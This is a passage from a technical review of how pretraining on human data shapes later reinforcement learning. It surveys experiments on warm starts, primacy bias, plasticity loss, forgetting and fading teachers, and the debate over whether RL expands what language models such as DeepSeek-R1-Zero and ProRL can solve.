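What counts as a new strategy also changes over time. The early 3-3 invasion, which a machine made popular, is now part of ordinary play, so a program trained on today's human games would learn it from human data.

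A fairer test would use the matched runs proposed for Go. Researchers could collect positions from both programs' games and use a network trained on games from before 2016 to find moves that people would almost never play. A third, stronger program could then check which of these moves were better than the usual human choice. Each start would need several runs, because chance also affects which moves a program learns to play. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero runs differing only in their random seed could settle on different replies to the same common chess opening. A difference between one human-started program and one random-started program may therefore have nothing to do with the human games.

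## Training experiments on what pretrained networks keep and lose

Pretraining on human games determines how likely an agent is to play each move when reinforcement learning begins, and the theory of coverage and the records of play are mostly about this effect. Pretraining also changes the network's weights, and two networks that play identically can still differ in how well they learn from new games. If pretraining leaves the network poor at learning from new games, the agent could stop improving even if it often tries the better moves.

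Testing what a pretrained network keeps or loses requires a control that trains on the same new data and differs only in its starting weights. Researchers have mostly run such tests on image classifiers, simulated robots and video games, where the earlier training didn't use human play. The results are about pretraining in general, so they apply to pretraining on human games only by analogy.

Earlier training can cause three separate problems. Suppose a Go program learns from human games and then improves through self-play, and an early 3-3 invasion works well in its own games.

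- **Primacy bias** is the tendency to overfit the earliest data. The program goes on underrating the invasion because it fitted the human games too closely, even though its own games now contradict them.
- **Loss of plasticity** is a general decline in the ability to learn. The program is slow to pick up any new pattern, including patterns that have nothing to do with human habits.
- **Forgetting** is the loss of old skills. The program learns the invasion but gets worse at ladders, which haven't come up much in its recent games.

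### Warm starts

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split a set of labelled images at random into two halves. They trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, then continued training it on the whole set, which is called a warm start. They also trained an identical network on the whole set from random weights. The warm-started networks fitted their training images as well as the others did, but usually classified fewer new images correctly.

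| Model and images | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, 10 kinds of object | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 18-layer residual network, 100 kinds of object | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| 18-layer residual network, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, 10 kinds of object | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Logistic regression has no hidden layers, and its loss has a single lowest point, so training ends up in about the same place from any start. Deep networks don't have this guarantee.

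The two halves of the data came from the same collection, so the first half contained nothing misleading. Even so, a few passes through it were enough to make later learning somewhat worse. If the result carries over to games, training on human play could have the same effect even if every human move were perfect.

Ash and Adams looked for learning rates and batch sizes that would remove the gap. Some warm-started networks matched the randomly initialized ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. They seem to have caught up by forgetting what they had learned from the first half of the data.

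Shrink and perturb, Ash and Adams's remedy, multiplies every weight by a factor λ below 1 and adds a little random noise before the new training starts. In a simple network with L layers and no constant terms, the shrinking multiplies the scores that go into the softmax by λ^L. With three layers and λ = 0.6, that factor is 0.216. A policy that gave the three moves in the earlier Go example 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% would then give them about 48%, 40% and 12%, before the noise is added. The moves stay in the same order, but their probabilities are much closer together. In this case, a method meant to help the weights learn would also improve coverage.

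Ash and Adams also tested networks that received 1,000 new images at a time. With λ = 0.6, shrink and perturb matched the accuracy of retraining from random weights each time, and training was much faster. After an ordinary warm start, new images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones, and shrinking the weights reduced the difference.

They also pretrained networks on one set of images and then trained them on a different set. Pretraining often helped when the new set was small and hurt when it was large. When the two sets were very different, a random start was sometimes better whatever the size of the new set. If games work the same way, human data would help an agent that can play only a few games against itself and might hold back one that can play millions.

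The effect may be smaller in self-play for two reasons. The warm-started networks had trouble generalizing from a fixed set of images, whereas a self-play agent keeps receiving new games. Ash and Adams also left out data augmentation and learning-rate schedules, which image classifiers normally use, so their networks were much less accurate than usual.

### Primacy bias and resets

A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data, so a bad start can also spoil the data it learns from later. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The agent stored its experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly drew training examples from it.

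In one experiment, an agent collected 100 data points, and researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on them before normal training resumed. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps. No practical system would train this way, and human datasets are far larger. The closest parallel in Go is the 2016 value network, which memorized the results of human games.

Another experiment separated the effect of the agent's weights from that of its data. The team trained an agent with nine updates per step, which made it perform badly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, and the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

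Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reset some of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tested it on three algorithms. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results. In the Atari games, a score of 1 matches a human player, and in the robot tasks the maximum is 1,000.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
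|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, robot control from exact positions | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from camera images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

After each reset, performance dropped and then usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the agent could relearn from its stored experience. Deleting that experience as well made the results much worse. Resets helped more when the agent trained more on each piece of data. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score.

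Berner and colleagues found that reusing data caused similar harm in small experiments for OpenAI Five, their Dota 2 agent. Training on each piece of game data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent.

In one of the robot tasks, balancing a pole, an agent made no progress even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. Resets solved the problem. If we saw only the agent's score, we might conclude that it had never found the right behaviour. Similarly, an agent that starts from human games and then stalls could have already played the better strategy without learning from it.

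### Loss of plasticity over long training

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks of equal difficulty. In each task, a network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images to learn to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The best networks got up to 88% of test images right in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

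In a second test, the network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old images too, so the test measured learning and not forgetting. After each addition, the team compared it with a network trained from random weights on the same images. Earlier training improved accuracy at first, but began to reduce it once there were more than 40 kinds of object. By 100, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from random weights.

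Earlier training helped in the first few rounds of Dohare and colleagues' experiment but hurt after a single round in Ash and Adams's, possibly because Dohare and colleagues used data augmentation and raised the learning rate again at the start of each round. This suggests that the damage from a single round of pretraining depends a lot on how the later training is done.

The team also trained a simulated ant to walk, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI Five used. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the ant learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt.

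The ant started from random weights, so starting without human data doesn't protect a network from losing plasticity. A long self-play run might cause the same decline, because the opponents keep changing as the agent improves. Human pretraining adds one more stage to such a run, and Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks.

Researchers have proposed several changes inside the network that could explain the loss.

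| Change | How to measure it | Why it could slow learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant units | Share of units that are active less than 1% of the time | A unit that always outputs zero receives no error signal, so its incoming weights stop changing |
| Loss of diversity | Number of independent patterns that account for 99% of a layer's activity | Units that do the same thing give the network fewer features to combine |
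| Growing weights | Average size of the weights | An update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less |
| Sharp loss surface | How fast the loss rises when the weights move a little | Updates of normal size overshoot |

A single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, illustrates sharpness. An update with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. With η = 0.1 and h = 10, one update reaches the minimum. With h = 30, each update doubles the distance from the minimum, so training diverges. Lowering η to 0.03 prevents this, but a part of the network where h is 1 would then need more than three times as many updates to learn.

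When Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant with constant friction, most of the network's units became dormant, the diversity of their activity fell sharply and the weights kept growing. Because these changes happened together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the collapse. A penalty on large weights reduced the decline but made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

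The team's own remedy, continual backpropagation, resets only the units that contribute least throughout training. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. In the test with 100 kinds of object, it replaced about one unit in the 512-unit final layer every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. Image classifiers trained with this method kept their ability to learn. The ant also kept improving throughout the run with constant friction when the team combined the method with a slight penalty on large weights.

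### OpenAI Five's Rerun

The largest comparison between inherited weights and a fresh start comes from Dota 2. OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its designers kept changing the game, the network and the rewards. To avoid restarting after each change, they altered the network so that it fit the new version and played as well as before. They called this surgery and did it more than 20 times.

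Afterwards the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the whole setup. With about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, a gap of about 20 points on the rating scale described earlier. It was still improving when the team stopped training. Berner and colleagues write that the inherited model "ultimately plateaued at a weaker skill level".

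Rerun suggests that inherited weights can limit an agent, but Rerun also had other advantages. It trained with the final settings from the beginning, while the older agent spent months on earlier versions of the game and on experiments with its settings. The older agent also moved to the latest Dota 2 version only eight days before its match against the world champions. To separate these explanations, the team could have continued training the old network in the final setup with as much compute as Rerun used.

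Both agents learned from self-play, so comparing them does not directly test the effect of human data. The team did notice a possible trace of early training in OpenAI Five's play. It first favoured large group fights, and its later style was closer to human play but kept many of its early characteristics.

### When the network loses skills it needs

The findings on primacy bias and plasticity suggest that erasing part of what a network has learned can help. But in other experiments, reinforcement learning destroyed useful pretrained skills. Baker and colleagues gave this as the reason their Minecraft agent did badly without a KL penalty, but they didn't measure the lost skills directly.

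Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, measured the skills that pretrained agents lose during fine-tuning. They divide a task into early situations, which the agent sees constantly, and later ones, which it reaches only after learning to get through the early part. While the agent practises the early part, its weights change, and it can lose its skill at the later part before it has a chance to use it.

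In one test, they pretrained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge from the seventh room onwards and then had it play from the beginning. While it was learning the earlier rooms, its success rate in the seventh room fell considerably. The rate started to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, but never returned to its original level.

In another test, a simulated robot arm had to complete four tasks in a row: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a bolt out of a wall, and pushing an object around a wall. The pretrained network could already do the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned no faster than a network trained from random weights. When it also rehearsed the old skills during training, it completed all four tasks 80% of the time, or about 95% success on each.

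The team compared several ways of keeping old skills. Two of them penalize KL(old‖new), where "old" is the pretrained policy, and differ in where they apply the penalty.

- Kickstarting applies the penalty in the situations that the agent currently meets.
- Rehearsal applies it in stored situations from the pretraining, whether or not the agent is meeting them now.

Kickstarting failed completely on Montezuma's Revenge and the robot arm. Pretraining hadn't covered the situations the agent met early in the task, so the penalty pushed it towards a policy that hadn't learned how to act in them. Rehearsal worked well in both cases because it protected the later skills and left the agent free to learn the early ones.

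On NetHack, a game set in a dungeon that is different every time, kickstarting worked best. The pretrained policy had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, from 115 billion recorded steps, and it scored about 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level of the dungeon, although the bot went much deeper. Its score fell and didn't recover with ordinary fine-tuning, but with kickstarting it rose above 10,000, which was then a record for neural networks in that setting.

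Forgetting in NetHack was sometimes a sensible response to the reward. Some levels contain a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward but unlocks equipment for later. The fine-tuned agent stopped solving these puzzles because other behaviour brought rewards sooner. Rehearsal kept the skill because the stored data included solved puzzles, while kickstarting had trouble keeping it because the agent hadn't yet reached the puzzles.

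The pretrained policies in these experiments came from a bot or from the agents' own earlier training, not from human play. The experiments still support Baker and colleagues' explanation, since human games are a common source of skills whose benefits come late. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that protecting a poor pretrained policy can stop the agent from improving.

### A teacher that fades

Schmitt and colleagues had measured this risk six years earlier. In Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a small trained agent acts as a teacher for a larger one that starts from random weights. The student minimizes

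reinforcement-learning loss + λ · H(teacher‖student),

where H is the cross-entropy between the two policies. Cross-entropy differs from KL(teacher‖student) only by an amount that the student can't change, so this is the looser of the two KL penalties described in the theory. The weight λ can change during training.

The test was a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, such as finding goals in mazes and tagging opponents with a laser. Scores are percentages of human performance, capped at 100 on each task. The table shows scores after 1 billion and 10 billion frames.

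| Agent | After 1 billion | After 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large agent without a teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Large agent, λ fixed at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Large agent, λ falling from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Large agent, λ falling from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |

The student with a fixed penalty was well ahead of the unaided agent after 1 billion frames, but then it barely improved and finished close to its teacher, and the unaided agent overtook it. This is direct experimental evidence that a prior can limit final performance. The limit came from the penalty, since the student began with random weights. When the penalty faded to zero within 2 billion frames, the student finished well above both its teacher and the unaided agent.

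The results aren't precise enough to show how fast to fade the penalty. Reducing λ from 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames gave 60.5, over 2 billion 51.5, and over 4 billion 50.3. The student with the 4-billion-frame schedule then trained for 6 billion frames without the penalty and still finished 1.6 points below the agent that never had a teacher, which could be a lasting effect of the teacher or chance. Schmitt and colleagues also let an automatic search adjust λ during training, which gave 56.9.

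A teacher can also expose a student to situations it might not reach alone. In a laser-tag task with one opponent, rewards were so rare that even an agent trained only on that task learned nothing. Another agent had learned a version with three opponents, where rewards are more common. A student taught by both agents learned the one-opponent version, and the automatic search quickly cut the influence of the teacher that had failed.

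### Which remedy suits which problem

Skill-preserving penalties are meant to stop new training from overwriting weights that hold a useful skill, while resets are meant to help units that stay dormant and learn nothing. One network can have both problems. A reset makes sense when the information the agent needs is also stored somewhere else, such as in a replay buffer. If the only copy of a skill is in the weights, a reset destroys it.

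| What the experimenter sees | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh network learns more from the agent's data than the agent did | Primacy bias or lost plasticity | Reset layers and keep the data, or shrink and perturb |
| A pretrained skill declines before the agent reaches the situations that need it | Forgetting | Rehearse the skill on stored situations |
| The agent gets worse in situations it meets from the start | Forgetting | A KL penalty in the situations it meets |
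| The agent stalls near the level of the pretrained policy while a penalty is active | A penalty that is too strong or lasts too long | Fade the penalty to zero |
| The better strategy never appears in the agent's data | Poor coverage | More exploration or better demonstrations |

AlphaStar reset some agents to the imitation policy, which could undo harm from later training but not harm from the imitation itself.

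A fading teacher can pass on what an old network does without passing on its weights. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*

A 2020 paper repeatedly replaces the agent's network within one training run. Each new network learns to imitate the current agent while also learning from reward, and the weight on imitation falls steadily to zero before the new network takes over. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) uses a small pretrained teacher to guide a network more than ten times its size, but only for the first 4 billion steps.

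The same approach could separate the two ways human games affect an agent, through its starting weights and through the preferences it learns. One run would start from human-trained weights, a second from random weights with the human-trained network as a teacher whose influence fades, and a third from random weights with no teacher. If the second agent finished stronger than the first, the human-trained weights would be holding the first one back, since both had the same human preferences to learn from. If the first two finished equally strong but weaker than the third, the preferences would be the more likely cause. None of the experiments above ran this test with human games.

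### Language models

Language models are pretrained mostly on human writing, so experiments on them test the effect of human data more directly than the robot and maze experiments do. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers published copies from different stages of pretraining. The team trained each copy further in the same way to follow instructions and averaged the results over three runs.

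Before the further training, copies pretrained on more text always performed better. Afterwards, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on a reasoning test, level with a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion.

The larger OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This isn't surprising if the effect depends on the number of training tokens per weight. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per weight, a ratio OLMo-7B would reach only at about 17 trillion tokens.

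Springer and colleagues then trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. At first, extra training improved the model more than it increased this damage, but later the added damage outweighed the improvement. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate.

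Their analysis of a simplified linear network shows why this can happen. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² of error but also adds about 2dγ²σ of error from the noise, where d is the number of dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added error is 0.5σ, so a feature of strength 2 removes 4 units of error and adds 1, while a feature of strength 0.1 removes 0.01 and adds 0.05. Networks of this kind learn strong features first, so long pretraining adds more and more weak features that add more error than they remove when the network is later changed.

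A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage but can also keep the model from learning the new task well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) later studied this part of the problem.

Springer and colleagues' main result is that the models forgot general abilities during the new training. In a few of the small models, performance on the new task also got worse with very long pretraining, even after the team tuned the learning rate. This second result is closer to the warm-start result from image classifiers.

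These experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, which the researchers left to future work, so they don't show whether long pretraining also makes a language model learn worse from reward. They also didn't test resets or a fading teacher. Wołczyk and colleagues didn't study models with more than a billion weights. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a systematic study of plasticity in large language models wasn't possible because a single training run costs millions of dollars.

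Nikishin and colleagues' cleanest test, giving the failed agent's data to a fresh network, is also hard to repeat with language models, because a model with random weights would have to learn language from the reinforcement-learning data alone. An earlier checkpoint from the same pretraining run is a more practical control. Researchers could apply the same reinforcement learning to OLMo-1B checkpoints from 1.5, 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, using only problems that all three solve equally often at the start. The checkpoints would then have similar coverage, so if the most heavily pretrained one improved least, its weights would be the likely reason.

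## Experiments on language models trained by reinforcement learning

A pretrained language model is much like a Go program that has learned to imitate human games but has not yet begun self-play. A complete answer corresponds to a game, and a program that checks the answer corresponds to the rules that decide who won.

The comparison with AlphaStar is imperfect because AlphaStar's replays came from the top 22% of players, while a language model's text mixes textbooks and research papers with wrong homework answers. Suppose 1% of the people who wrote about a kind of problem could solve it, and the question gives no hint about which of them to imitate. A perfect imitator would then solve it 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning could raise that to nearly 100% without making the model better than the best of those writers.

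Self-play also gives a Go program an opponent that keeps improving. The difficulty of a mathematics problem is fixed, and a model learns nothing more from a problem that it always solves or always fails.

The biggest difference from Go is that a language model starting from random weights would almost never earn a reward. If it picked uniformly at random from 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10^25 attempts.

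### What "zero" means in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained more like AlphaGo Master than AlphaGo Zero, because it began from weights trained on human data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. "Zero" means that DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training the base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning in those examples would limit what the model explored.

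For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned a reward r for a correct result (and for the right format), and training weighted it by

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the question.

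The run lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through a training set of about 208,000 questions. A question that the model solves 1% of the time would get about 26 attempts over the run, with a 23% chance that at least one is right. Most of the progress on hard questions therefore had to come from what the model learned on easier ones.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the gain came from longer answers, as accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. DeepSeek also used a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of reset on theoretical grounds.

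During training, the model began to check its own work and to write "wait" before reconsidering a step. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model found for itself. But in the appendix, DeepSeek reports that the pretraining text contained many examples of worked reasoning in mathematics and code, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones.

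DeepSeek's results weakly support its suspicion that human examples can limit a model. An intermediate version of its next model, DeepSeek-R1, was trained on a few thousand examples of conversational, human-style reasoning and scored only 59.0% on AIME. The finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, but scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The evidence is weak because DeepSeek attributes the drop to 59.0% to the small number of examples, and the finished model was also trained for other goals, such as helpfulness and keeping to one language.

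### Measuring what a model can solve

A score of 77.9% on one attempt doesn't show whether R1-Zero solved anything that its base model could not. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@100 | pass@1,024 |
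|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from zero to 50%, training has taken the model past its starting point, because no amount of sampling from the base model would have produced a solution. A rise from 1% to 50% makes the model far more useful but doesn't show this, because anyone with a way of checking answers could have got the solution from the base model in a few hundred attempts.

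No number of attempts can show that a model's success rate is exactly zero, and a softmax never produces one. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and after 16,384 failures it could be as high as 0.02%. A claim that the base model never solves a problem therefore means only that it failed in every attempt sampled.

A trained model can also solve more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while the trained model has a 70% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42% of the problems on average and the base model 2%. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 98% and the trained model 60%.

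### Evidence that the base model sets the limit

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were mainly Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. The tests covered six sets of mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In almost every comparison, the trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

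The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those 20.

In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues tracked both measures on 2,000 competition problems used for training and 821 held back for testing.

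| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

As training continued, the model became more reliable but could solve fewer problems at all. By step 450, it could solve about 43 fewer test problems. But each step used 128 problems, so by then the model had trained on every problem in its training set about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero trained on most of its questions once or twice. The growing gap between training and test scores on one attempt suggests that the model was overfitting its small training set, which might explain some of the decline in the number of problems it could solve.

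The size of the loss also depended on the algorithm. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1% on the test problems with 256 attempts per problem. The evidence that reinforcement learning added little is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always causes a loss.

Adding a KL penalty towards the base model reduced coverage further. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the model did about as well as without the penalty when given one attempt, but much worse when given 128. The algorithm uses KL(new‖old), which does little to stop a model from dropping some of its old answers. That explains why the penalty did little to preserve the base model's range of answers, but not why coverage fell further.

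Yue and colleagues argue that the pretrained prior both helps and limits reinforcement learning. It lets the model earn rewards, but nearly all the model's samples stay close to it and most that stray are nonsense, so training reinforces what was already there. Their one positive result came from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so imitating better data raised the limit on what the model could solve, which training on rewards had not done.

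*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds the same pattern in 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though school-level problems are the ones a base model could most likely already solve. The paper attributes most of the benefit of short training to better formatting, and finds a modest gain in reasoning from longer training.

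### Lucky guesses

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. In a set of school-level problems, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, after they set aside one ambiguous case. For the trained model, the AIME 2024 result was 4 of 6.

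Such checks are harder than they sound. One of the base model's answers that the paper presents as correct reaches the right total, 73, through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds four groups of residents to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

Guessing probably helps the base model more. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand times. If 5% of a model's answers were no better than blind guesses, 8,192 attempts at a problem would include about 410 guesses, with a 34% chance that at least one was right. Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat its most common answer, so it tries fewer different guesses than a base model does.

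Guessing is least likely to succeed on programming tasks, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on these tasks, so guessing can't fully explain it.

### Does longer training break through?

The main evidence on the other side in 2025 came from ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA. They argued that a model trained for long enough can solve problems that its base model misses even when sampled many times, and that the contrary results came from fields such as mathematics, where the base models were already well trained. The recipe included a KL penalty whose reference model was periodically reset.

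*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested ProRL's models directly. For each problem, it checked which of the two models had solved it at least once, mostly with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts, rather than comparing average scores.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
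| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion weights) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Sampling is random, so even two identical models would each solve a few problems that the other missed. Chance would split those problems about evenly. A split of 48 against 175 is far too lopsided to be chance, but the 16 against 23 for Phi-4 could easily be.

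ProRL's gains also look better relative to the number of problems left to gain, since the starting model had already solved about three quarters of them. ProRL solved 5.7% of the 841 problems the starting model had missed and lost 6.8% of the 2,563 it had solved, so training gained new problems at nearly the same rate as it lost old ones. Of the 48 gains, 39 came outside mathematics, as the argument in ProRL would predict.

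ProRL solved 96% of hard puzzles about colouring the points of a graph in one attempt, while its starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%. ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts in three kinds of task, including a larger version of the same puzzle, but fell behind in others. One task asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals. ProRL solved 28% of these problems in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. Each answer is a single whole number, so some of the starting model's later successes may be lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they check only final answers on some tasks, and that rare false successes can matter with this many attempts.

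They also followed a 1.5-billion-weight model through 300 steps of training with another algorithm. On a set of olympiad problems, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, with 61 problems lost and 5 gained. On AIME 2025, it was above its starting point at step 60 and below it by step 300, but the total change between those steps was only two problems out of 30. When they trained a different model by supervised learning on the same data used for reinforcement learning, coverage held steady or grew on all six benchmarks. The gains probably came from having worked solutions to copy, as in distillation.

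The starting model for ProRL was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned from answers that reinforcement learning had improved. Its large coverage therefore doesn't measure what human text alone supplies. Runs of 300 or 450 steps are also short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) reasonably concludes that the results from prolonged training limit the "reweighting only" view to the training lengths and recipes tested so far.

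### Controlling what the model saw first

Nobody knows exactly what is in the text that commercial-scale models learn from, so a solution that looks new may already have appeared in it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on artificial data.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems with known solution steps. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step and the result were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

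On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues had found with ordinary models. But when Zhang and colleagues trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose both on those and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. They conclude that the two sides of the dispute had tested different kinds of problem, and that reinforcement learning can't expand what a model can solve where pretraining already covered the problems, but helps most on problems just beyond the model's ability.

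A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from one setting. The pretraining data included problems of every length in setting A (such as animals in a zoo) but only the simplest, two-operation problems in setting B (such as teachers in a school). Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths from both settings. When setting B made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skill to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

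This is the most direct evidence about what the human data has to contain. The pretraining data needed the basic pieces but not the finished strategy. That fits the Go records, where Master's early 3-3 invasion was a familiar move put to a new use. Rarity also mattered, since including a piece at only 0.1% was effectively no better than leaving it out. The 1% figure comes from a small model and artificial problems, though, and a larger model or a longer run might need less.

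With the total computing budget fixed, models that used part of it for extra imitation (supervised training on problems with 11 to 14 operations) and the rest for reinforcement learning beat models that used all of it for reinforcement learning by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

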